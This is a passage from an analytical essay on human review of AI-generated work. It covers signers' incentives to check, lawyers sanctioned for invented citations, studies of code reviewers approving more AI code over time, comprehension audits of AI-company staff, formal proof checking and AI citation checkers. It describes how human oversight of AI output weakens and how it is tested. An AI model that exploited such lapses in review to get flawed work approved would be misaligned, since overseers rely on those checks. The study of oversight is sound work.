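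## Do signers check less as time goes on?

Most experiments on catching AI errors test people for a few hours. A professional may sign AI work for years, and most of what she sees will be fine. Over that time she could get better at spotting the tool's usual mistakes or stop looking for them.

### What the signer gains by checking

The Hand formula counts everyone's losses. A signer who thinks only of herself counts the penalty she would suffer, and only if somebody traces the error to her. If q is the chance of that and F is the penalty, including lost clients and reputation as well as fines, checking pays her only when

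p × s × q × F > the cost of the check

The two-hour check of the ten-hour job might cost $600 of her time and catch 60% of errors. If q is 20% and F is $20,000, the check pays only when more than 25% of the AI's work contains a serious error. At an error rate of 10%, she spends $600 to avoid $240 in expected penalties. If she catches only a third of the errors, which is closer to what the experiments found, the error rate would have to be above 45% for the check to pay.

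As the AI improves, she has even less reason to check. At an error rate of 2%, the same check saves her $48. It would pay for itself only if q × F reached $50,000, which means a penalty of $250,000 if she still had a one in five chance of getting caught.

As AI improves, it makes sense to check less, up to a point, because there are fewer errors to find. But the selfish signer stops checking too early. If an escaped error does $50,000 of harm to everyone combined, the check is worth doing whenever p is above 2%. When p is between 2% and 25%, she should check even though she would lose money by doing so.

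By the same formula, signers will probably keep looking up citations but stop searching for missing arguments. Looking up thirty citations takes an hour, or $300, and catches almost every invented case. A judge can find an invented case just as easily, so q is high. If q is 50%, the lookup saves more than it costs whenever more than 3% of briefs contain an invented case. Searching for missing arguments takes eight hours, or $2,400, and hardly anyone will trace a missing argument to the signer. If q is 1%, the search costs more than it saves, even if every brief has a gap and the signer always finds it.

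Her own experience can also mislead her. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 10% of jobs and she skips the check on twenty of them. About two errors get through, but with q at 20% she has a two in three chance of never hearing about either. She may reasonably feel that the checks were a waste of time.

Many professionals check the work as a matter of conscience, so the formula poorly predicts what any one person will do. It is more useful for seeing how the pressure on signers changes as AI improves, and that pressure also acts on the firms that set their deadlines.

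### Do sanctions keep lawyers checking?

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that penalties work in law. In Cao's model, people inspect work to distinguish what took years of human learning from cheap AI output. Inspection is worthwhile only if its reliability, multiplied by the difference in value between the two kinds of work, exceeds its cost. As AI output looks more like careful human work, inspection becomes less reliable, and at some point people rationally stop doing it.

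Cao thinks this has already happened on content platforms and is happening in academic publishing, where there are too many papers to check. But lawyers now check AI-written briefs because they lose more by not checking than by checking. In one of Cao's publishing examples, an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, found fabricated citations in at least 50. Three to five experts had already reviewed each of those papers. Unlike the lawyers, these reviewers are normally anonymous and risk nothing by missing a fake citation.

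The claim about lawyers has less evidence to support it. Cao cites sanctions and court orders, which show that penalties exist, but gives no figures on how many lawyers check their briefs.

Rodriguez concludes that the same sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. A penalty deters people when it is certain, severe and quick, and Rule 11 does badly on all three. Some judges only warn a lawyer who cites invented cases. An opponent who wants sanctions for a fake citation must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw it, and a lawyer who does so escapes the motion. An Indiana court dealing with a lawyer who had filed invented citations three times noted that penalties on other lawyers "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent".

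The incentive formula supports Rodriguez's point about severity. Even if discovery were certain, the highest individual fine in Rodriguez's list, $7,500, would justify the $600 check only if the error rate p were above 13%. The largest award of an opponent's legal fees, $85,567.75, would justify the check at an error rate of about 6%, even with a one in five chance of discovery. Courts have also made lawyers report themselves to their state bar and have removed them from cases, so fines alone understate F.

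But small fines don't fully explain the citation cases. If a thirty-citation brief has a 26% chance of containing a fake citation, as in the earlier example, and the fine is $5,000, the $300 lookup costs less than the expected fine as long as the chance of discovery is above about 23%. Lawyers who skipped the lookup probably misjudged p. According to Rodriguez, the lawyers in *Mata* did not realize that ChatGPT could invent cases. Someone who believes p is zero will not check, however large the penalty. The early sanctions may have helped more by publicizing the risk than by punishing anyone.

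The fall in case counts during 2026 can't settle the argument, because Charlotin attributes it largely to better tools. Cao and Rodriguez may well each be right about part of the work. Perhaps more lawyers now look up citations, which judges can easily test, but few do the slower checks that nobody can see.

Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation.

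### Reviewers of AI-written code

Law firms don't publish records of how carefully they check, but software teams often do. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, approving a pull request is a modest form of attestation, and the site logs who reviewed each request, when, and what they wrote.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. Their 11,429 reviews covered about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half.

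The change looks larger when the reviews are divided into ten steps of experience. From the first step to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. Even in the last step, most reviews ended without an approval, so the group was far from rubber-stamping.

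Yu and colleagues tested some simple explanations. The pull requests did not get smaller. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general, since the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Approvals of AI code also depended much less on the date than on how many AI pull requests a person had reviewed. If updates to the agents had improved the code for everyone at once, the date should have mattered more.

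### Twice as much to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that gave its engineers almost unlimited AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

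Volume had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without a written comment roughly doubled.

| Share of all pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
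| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The total number of commented reviews probably rose, though, because the number of reviewers grew by half and the typical reviewer commented as often as before. This suggests that the company's engineers did more careful reviewing in total, but the number of changes grew faster.

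Pull requests with a commented review also took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took more than 63 hours to get through. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by giving a smaller share of its changes this kind of review. A reviewer may still read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, so the number of comments is only a rough guide to how much reviewers read.

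Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per line of code fell to 36% of their starting rate on pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% on those without. Some of the second group was probably AI-written too, because the researchers could detect AI only where it had left a trace.

The typical regular contributor to these projects submitted 183% more code than before. Comments per line roughly halved while the amount of code almost tripled, which suggests that reviewers wrote at least as many comments in total as before. The share of pull requests without signs of AI that had at least one formal review stayed at about 80%, so a manager who tracked only whether reviews took place would have missed the drop in comments per line.

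### Justified trust, overload or habituation

Reviewers may be approving more AI code because the code has improved. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out, since they had no direct measure of code quality and all the main agents were updated in 2025. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely. But the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56).

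I don't put much weight on that argument. Reviewers often comment because they have found a problem, so a reviewer who reads just as carefully will write fewer comments when the code is better. The link with experience isn't conclusive either, because people who review many AI changes also learn which kinds are safe and how to give the agent better instructions.

The evidence on what happened after merging is mildly reassuring. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These figures would probably have shown a sudden collapse in quality, but they capture only errors that somebody notices quickly. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands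 may cause no trouble until someone has to change it.

Overload fits the results from this company and the open-source AI projects best. A person with a fixed number of hours for reviewing has to spend less time on each change when the number of changes doubles. That would explain why commented reviews per person stayed flat, and why comments also became sparser on code without signs of AI. It doesn't easily explain the results from Yu and colleagues, because an overloaded reviewer would presumably approve human code with little checking too, and approvals of human code fell.

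Habituation is automation complacency that develops over months: people inspect less because nothing bad has happened, regardless of workload. Yu and colleagues favor this explanation, combined with a growing workload, and it would explain why reviewers became more lenient only towards AI code. But justified trust would produce much the same data. None of the three studies measured whether experienced reviewers still catch errors known to be present, which is needed to distinguish the two.

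The software's users are better off only if the code improved faster than the checking declined. If a reviewer goes from catching 60% of serious errors to catching a third, the code must contain 40% fewer of them for the number that get through to stay the same.

### Signs of stricter review

Some evidence contradicts a steady decline in checking. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked at merged pull requests from AI agents in public projects. In mid-2025, more than half had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written code. Developers seem to have started out merging AI code unchecked and later decided to review more of it.

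These findings conflict less than they seem to. The data from Yu and colleagues end in July 2025, about when this decline began, and measure how people review, while Agarwal and colleagues measure whether anyone reviews at all. A team that starts requiring a review of every AI change could easily end up with more reviews and less care in each.

Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their findings can reverse with reasonable changes in method. In 40.1% of AI pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. AI code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Many signers are in the same position as this developer. For example, a lawyer who asks an AI for a brief is often the only person who reads it before it goes to the court.

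Reviewers at the company with the doubled workload checked AI code at least as closely as other code. After the June 2025 announcement, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. This is evidence against blind trust in AI code, but because it compares two kinds of code over the same period, it can't show whether attention to both was falling.

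Reviewers often report becoming more careful. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey in which 125 of 200 substantive responses described deeper checks of AI code, such as running it or testing unusual cases, because it can look clean and still be wrong. One reviewer used to glance over routine code and test additions but now examined them with "maximum scrutiny". People tend to overrate their own diligence, and careless reviewers are probably less likely to answer a survey about reviewing, but the answers still show that many reviewers know the risk.

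The studies are therefore good evidence that each line of code gets less human attention than it used to, mainly because there is much more code, but weaker evidence that individual reviewers grow careless over time. Either finding may not hold in law or medicine, because programmers can run automated tests on a change before approving it, and a lawyer has no comparable test for an argument.

### Signing in bulk before generative AI

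Two older American cases show what can happen when the signer's incentives are very weak. In both, the work was organized so that signers did hardly any careful checking from the start, rather than checking less and less over time.

In 2010, it emerged that large mortgage companies had been foreclosing on homes using affidavits, or sworn statements, that nobody had properly checked. The signers swore that they personally knew the facts of each loan. One GMAC Mortgage employee testified that he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, which allows about a minute for each if he did nothing else at work.

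Most homeowners did not fight their foreclosures in court, so for years hardly anyone had a reason to question a signer, and q was close to zero. That changed when lawyers for a few homeowners questioned signers under oath. The companies replied that p was low, because the borrowers really had fallen behind on their payments. But that did not excuse the affidavits, because the signers had sworn to knowledge they did not have. In 2012, five of the largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

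The other case concerns Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx, which compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses that justify it. When the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, doctors employed by Cigna signed the denials in batches, according to former employees. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One former Cigna doctor said signing fifty took ten seconds. Every month, the company sent its doctors a scorecard of how many cases they had handled.

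Cigna called the story inaccurate. It said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims, and sorts codes without algorithms or AI. Patients have already been treated when PxDx is used, and Cigna said most owe nothing extra after a denial. It also said that its medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match, but it didn't say how long those reviews take, and the 94% covers claims that no doctor needed to deny.

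One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician, kept appealing, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary. Few people go that far, and in one document Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal.

At that rate, a health plan would lose money by finding its own mistakes, even if the doctor's time were free. If a doctor opened the file and found that a $350 denial was wrong, the plan would have to pay the $350. If nobody opened it, the plan would pay only when the patient appealed and won, or at most $17.50 on average. Cigna says that any savings go to its clients, mostly employers, and not to its own profits, but the patient is no better off either way.

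Only an outside penalty could change this calculation. Courthouse News reported that in March 2025 a federal judge let part of a proposed class action against Cigna go ahead, given that the company itself required a doctor to evaluate whether care was needed. In its answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026. The trial was scheduled for November 30, 2027, more than five years after the denials.

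## What keeps a human check from becoming a formality?

Better AI gives a selfish signer less reason to check. Firms and regulators can counter this by testing the check, so that a signer who skips it risks getting caught even when the AI's work is sound. They can also try to raise s, the catch rate, by changing what the checker sees first or how much work she must review.

### Planting known errors

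Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so airports show them artificial ones. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener gets a message that the threat was artificial if she raises the alarm, or that she missed it if she doesn't react in time. The bag is harmless, so a miss does no damage.

Laboratory experiments give the idea some support. In the luggage searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed far more tools when tools were rare. Wolfe's team (2007) later tried several ways to prevent this, and most failed. Interrupting the search with short sessions in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right did help. Afterwards they missed fewer rare targets. But they had become more willing to call something a target and no better at telling targets from clutter,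 which also means more false alarms. A signer who became more suspicious in this way would spend extra time on passages that were fine.

Practice on artificial threats doesn't guarantee good security. US airports had been projecting fake threats into baggage X-ray images for years when ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One investigator had taped the item to his back, where a baggage X-ray couldn't show it. Similarly, planted errors test checkers only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

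Seeded errors appeal to people who sign AI work mainly because they replace a guess about s with a measurement. Suppose a firm plants 20 errors in a lawyer's AI drafts over a year and she finds seven, for an estimated catch rate of 35%. If she also finds 14 errors that nobody planted, the drafts probably contained about 40 such errors (14 divided by 0.35), of which about 26 got through. Software engineers have used this calculation since the 1970s.

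The estimate is rough, since someone who finds seven out of twenty could plausibly have a true s from 18% to 57%. Finding 35 out of 100 narrows the range to 26% to 45%. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied whether airports could use projected images to rate individual screeners. They recommended pooling a lot of data and using a large library of threats that represent what screeners need to find. A screener sees enough bags for this to work, but a lawyer who signs fifty briefs a year has too few to check, so her firm would do better to measure s for the whole office.

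Errors planted to test a reviewer also need to be about as hard to find as the real ones. A lawyer who finds every invented citation has shown only that she looks up citations. To test for omissions, the firm could delete a controlling case from a sound brief and see whether the reviewer notices. Deleting the case takes seconds, although someone has to know the law well enough to choose it.

Somebody must then restore the original text before the brief goes out, which is easy if the firm keeps a clean copy and files only that. A false allergy planted in a live patient record is much more dangerous, because another doctor could act on it before anyone removes it, so hospitals should plant errors only in practice copies.

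Planted errors could be as useful for motivating signers to check as for measurement. At a 2% error rate, the two-hour check in the earlier example saved the signer only $48 in expected penalties but took $600 of her time. Suppose her firm plants an error in one job in five, and the check catches 60% of them. Checking is then worth her time if missing a planted error costs her more than $5,000, perhaps through a smaller bonus or a temporary loss of signing authority. This figure does not depend on how often the AI is wrong, so the incentive remains as the AI improves.

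### Making someone answer for the check

Telling people that they will have to account for their decisions takes much less work than planting errors. In the 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, people who felt accountable verified more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then compared kinds of accountability in a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Participants showed less automation bias if they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A firm that instead judges reviewers by how many items they clear, as Cigna did with its monthly scorecards, should not expect the same benefit.

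The effect may be smaller for professionals. Mosier and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots a similar instruction, and it made no clear difference. But pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. A lawyer who signs a brief is already accountable for it, so a reminder will probably change her behavior less than a realistic chance that someone will ask how she checked it.

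Requiring a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted work as well, another common proposal, doesn't necessarily catch more errors. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong advice. Those crews worked together, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from two people who judge separately, as radiologists do when they read the same mammogram. But a senior lawyer will find it harder to judge a brief independently when it is already finished and a junior has approved it.

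The second approver also needs the power to stop the work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. In an advisory review, a software change can go ahead even if the reviewer rejects it, whereas a gate connects the decision to the system that runs the change, so a rejection blocks it. By that standard, a partner who receives a brief ten minutes before the filing deadline is giving an advisory review, whatever the firm's policy calls it.

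### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

Physicians defer to an AI more when they see its answer first, so an obvious remedy is to hide the answer until they form their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people who had to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

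These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced overreliance on the AI, compared with showing its suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so busy professionals would probably look for ways around them. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

Forcing people to answer first can also make them reject good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They may have become attached to their first answer. Recording that answer did not make the task take longer, but it might in work where forming a view takes more than the few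 minutes an X-ray needs.

For the lawyer with the AI-written brief, forming a full independent view of the unsettled points would take about eight hours, most of the time she hoped to save. She could instead spend half an hour, before opening the draft, listing the arguments and controlling cases she expects to find. This helps most with omissions, because she can compare the draft with a list she made independently. The list can't reveal a case she has never heard of, and given the radiologists' experience, she should be careful not to strike out a good argument just because it wasn't on her list.

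### Limits on what one person approves

Planted errors and forced judgments do little to help a reviewer who has no time. US rules limit how many smears a laboratory screener may examine in a day, and firms could similarly limit how many AI jobs a reviewer may sign, based on how long a proper check takes. If a check takes two hours, the limit would be about four jobs a day. Such a rule would have barred anyone from signing 10,000 foreclosure affidavits a month.

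The cap is hard to maintain when AI produces work faster than people can check it. At the software company where the number of changes grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, keeping each reviewer's load constant would have required about twice as many reviewers or half as many changes. A cap also doesn't ensure that reviewers use the time it gives them to check the work.

Firms can improve what reaches the reviewer. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational company. The strategies developers rated most helpful included giving code review more support and resources, and moving work back to the author, for example through an extra check before submission. The survey recorded developers' opinions and did not measure how many errors reviewers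 caught. Work moved to the author also still has to be done. *Verified, not generated* makes the same point about a tutor who checked AI study materials so that students had less checking to do, and notes that universities tend to leave such work out of their workload models. If a firm doesn't schedule hours for checking, people may well skip it.

Yu and colleagues propose three further measures for software teams, though they have not tested them:

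- rotation, so that no reviewer handles too large a share of the AI's changes
- streak audits, in which a second person inspects the work after one reviewer has approved many changes in a row
- dashboards that show reviewers how their approval rate has moved, next to the defects that came to light later.

The finding that people approve more AI code as they review more of it is a reason to rotate reviewers. If four people share the work equally, each takes four times as long to reach the same number of reviews. But if approvals rise because reviewers have learned which changes are safe, rotation wastes useful experience. Rotation also adds little work only where a newcomer can understand the material quickly. A lawyer who takes over the review of a brief halfway through a case, for example, has to learn the case first.

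Long streaks of approvals become weaker evidence of careless review as the AI improves, because even a perfect reviewer will produce more of them. She will approve 20 changes in a row about 12% of the time if 90% of the AI's changes are acceptable, and about 67% of the time if 98% are. Planting an error in the middle of a streak would be more informative, since a careful reviewer ought to reject it.

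Time logs can expose the worst cases, since nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. But a long recorded time is poor evidence of care. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier work to 13.5 hours in their later work, while their comments became sparser. The requests were probably waiting in a queue. A log of which documents the signer opened is better evidence. A lawyer who never opened a case can't have read it for this brief, although she could open all thirty without reading any.

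### When AI writes most of the code

The most demanding remedy comes from a proposal for companies that build AI, where people now approve large amounts of work they did not write. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and 75% by 2026, with human developers reviewing it afterwards. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, and OpenAI's president put his company's figure at 80%.

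Writing code is only part of the research. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, as Bodkin and colleagues note. On the company's scale, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, gives a more restrained account. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and said people were still involved, although AI had automated some parts.

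Google's findings and Anthropic's figures don't directly conflict because they measure different things. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that no leading AI company has published a measure of how well its people understand what the AI produces. Someone can redirect an agent without understanding its work, just by reporting that a test failed and asking it to try again. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes "days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

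### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies test this understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. A contribution may consist of hundreds of saved code changes across many pull requests, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it.

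The auditors work inside the company for months and need about as much technical knowledge as its own experts. They study the code, experiments and records before telling the team that they have chosen its work. The meeting follows soon after, so the team has little time to cram. It resembles a thesis defense and lasts perhaps ninety minutes. The team may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyze it or answer questions. Team members must say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work.

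For each important part of the work, at least one team member must be able to answer questions, but no one member has to know everything. The auditors expect the team to understand the design, the code and the research process thoroughly, and to know the findings well. They don't expect anyone to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field knows, which answers the objection that nobody fully understands these models.

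Auditors give the team a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, and one critical gap is enough to fail. The company must then pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution until the team closes the gap. After repeated failures, a department can lose its authority to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold as if it had failed.

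The clean-sample formula gives the number of audits. If a quarter of contributions would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, assuming failures are independent and auditors recognize every one. The table shows how that chance falls when fewer contributions would fail, or when auditors recognize only 60% of failures.

| Contributions that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find a failure | Chance if auditors recognize 60% |
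|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 94% |
| 10% | 83% | 65% |
| 5% | 58% | 40% |

Seventeen audits are therefore enough to detect a company that has broadly lost track of its own work. They are much less likely to catch the problem when it is confined to a single team, so Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to follow warning signs. They suggest using records of people's exchanges with AI agents to measure how often and how long people inspect the output, and how much they question it.

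No company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, with two full-time auditors working for about three months. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the company's, not counting onboarding and system access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, which is modest for months of research on a major AI model but far too much for a brief that takes twenty hours.

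### What a passed audit leaves open

A team can understand its work perfectly and still be wrong. Under the proposed grading rules, errors of scientific judgment do not count as failures of comprehension, and auditors mention them only in their recommendations. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a team takes a shortcut under deadline pressure and passes because it understands the system, including the part it put off. Similarly, a lawyer could explain every argument in her brief without knowing that a better one exists.

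Asking whether a person understands the work is still useful, because someone who can't explain it has little chance of noticing that it is wrong. The auditors can also settle that question in an afternoon, while finding out whether the work is right could take them as long as doing it again.

Teams can also rehearse for an audit. Auditors can counter this by giving short notice, asking unexpected follow-up questions, and looking for records made at the time of the work, but a clever researcher could still learn a good deal in a few days. Her studying has some value, since she ends up understanding the system. But she approved the work before she understood it, and nobody makes her study the contributions that the auditors didn't choose.

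Punishing people who fail would give them a stronger reason to prepare, but also to bluff. Bodkin and colleagues rule out discipline or bad performance reviews for individuals. The halted release puts pressure on the organization instead. A company racing its competitors would feel that pressure strongly, which would give it an equally strong reason to want lenient auditors.

Auditors who depend on the company for money or access may give it the findings it wants. Auditors' findings are also hard for outsiders to check. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had secured the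 right to say so. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside AI companies. If so, the public has to rely on auditors whose evidence it mostly can't see. Bodkin and colleagues' strongest safeguard is a legal requirement for external audits by an auditor the company doesn't choose.

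A run of passes would also be ambiguous, because it could mean either that everyone understands the work or that the audits are too easy. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell which from their pilot. Planted failures could help here as well. The company could send a few people who have read only a summary of a project, present them as its authors, and see whether the auditors fail them.

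### Adding hours to a check that already takes too long

All of these measures use time that the AI was supposed to save. Suppose a law firm adopts a small version of the audit, in which a partner spends five hours preparing for and questioning a colleague, and the colleague spends one hour. If the firm audits one brief in twenty, that adds 18 minutes to the average brief. Listing the expected arguments in advance adds another half hour.

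For the lawyer whose full check takes nineteen hours, the extra 48 minutes use up most of the hour the AI saved her. Checking now takes her 99% as long as writing the brief would, up from 95%, so the AI would have to get the brief right more than 99% of the time for her to save time on average. She should write the brief herself, or give the AI only the parts she can check quickly.

The same 48 minutes can be worthwhile when the check is short. In the ten-hour job, where the AI leaves a serious error in 10% of cases, a two-hour check may catch only a third of them. If the list and the prospect of an audit raised that share to 60%, they would prevent an error in about one job in 37, which would justify the time whenever an error does more harm than losing 30 hours of work. Whether they would raise the share that much is unknown, but a firm could find out by planting errors before and after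 it introduces the two measures.

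## Can another AI do the checking?

Audits and planted errors can make a human check more reliable, but they also make it take longer. A machine could save time by proving that the work is correct, by judging it as a human reviewer would, or by gathering the evidence so that the signer's own check goes faster.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language that a program called a proof assistant can read. Lean, one such program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Its kernel, the part that checks the steps, is small enough for people to inspect and works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. So if Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true as stated, even if an AI arrived at the proof by guesswork.

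The person who signs for the theorem still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what she meant. Suppose she wants a result about even numbers, but the formal version mistakenly covers only numbers that are both even and odd. No such number exists, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. She can find the mistake by reading the statement and its definitions. That takes the same time whether the proof has ten lines or ten thousand, so checking takes less time relative to doing the work as proofs get longer.

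Lean can check work only after somebody has written down exactly what would make it correct. Very little professional work comes with such a statement, and nobody can write one for "this brief makes the best available argument" or "this treatment suits this patient". Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something the customer needs.

### Extending proof to law

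*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes applying this method to law. An AI would translate statutes and precedents into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for legal rules. A small kernel would then check the result, for example by confirming that every set of facts leads to an outcome and that no two exceptions conflict. Catala has already exposed an error in the software that calculates French family benefits.

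How much the kernel could guarantee depends on the legal question. When a rule leaves no room for interpretation, the kernel could guarantee that the answer follows from the formal version. In German law, for example, a one-month period that would end on February 31 ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that is a weekend or holiday. Calculating deadlines correctly matters because missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims, according to an Oregon insurer's figure that Heydari and Leowald cite. However, a lawyer can also miss a deadline that she calculated correctly.

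For a question that needs judgment, the kernel could check only the structure of the argument. For example, US courts consider five factors when deciding whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. The kernel could confirm that a brief addresses all five in the right order, but not that the activity is "economic in nature". It would catch a missing factor, because the legal test lists them, but not a missing precedent.

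The formal version of a rule may also misstate the law. In one experiment the paper cites, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of its code had valid syntax, but code with valid syntax can still state the wrong rule. Experts would have to check each translation, but they could do so once for everyone who uses that rule. Heydari and Leowald have not tested their design against other legal AI. They expect the area that needs judgment to shrink as courts settle more questions, but the lawyer with the AI-written brief is arguing a point that courts have not settled.

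### AI that checks citations

Most AI reviewers read the work and give an opinion, which lets them review almost anything but doesn't guarantee that the work is correct. At the software company where the number of changes tripled, automated tools already review more changes than people do.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how well AI reviewers find errors in legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI was unlikely to have written them, and planted errors in half. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided, most of them wrong. The reviewers could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

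| Reviewer | Errors missed | Flags that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search tools | 15.6% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5 without search tools | 41.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search tools | 37.2% | 23.9% |

Newer models would probably do better, but catching more errors may still mean raising more false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the whole collection were wrong. If the test excerpts had a similar share of wrong citations and each flag concerned a different citation, GPT-5 with search tools wrongly flagged about 40% of the correct citations and Claude Code about 6%.

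In a thirty-citation brief with one bad citation, GPT-5 would therefore flag about twelve sound citations and Claude Code about two. Reading those cases would take the lawyer about four hours with GPT-5 or 40 minutes with Claude Code, compared with ten hours for reading all thirty. But GPT-5 would miss the bad citation about one time in six, and Claude Code more than one time in three.

The results also depend on the kind of error. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the altered quotations, even though the researchers had changed only a word or two in each. A person skimming the brief would probably miss most of them. GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the misstated holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

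Some of these failures would be easy to reduce. The test set included 132 sound citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them. A commercial database would probably prevent many of those false alarms. Over a third of the misses that Liu and colleagues analyzed happened because GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit before verifying the citation.

Every error in this test was present in the text, so the scores don't cover omissions.

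### Judging research proposals

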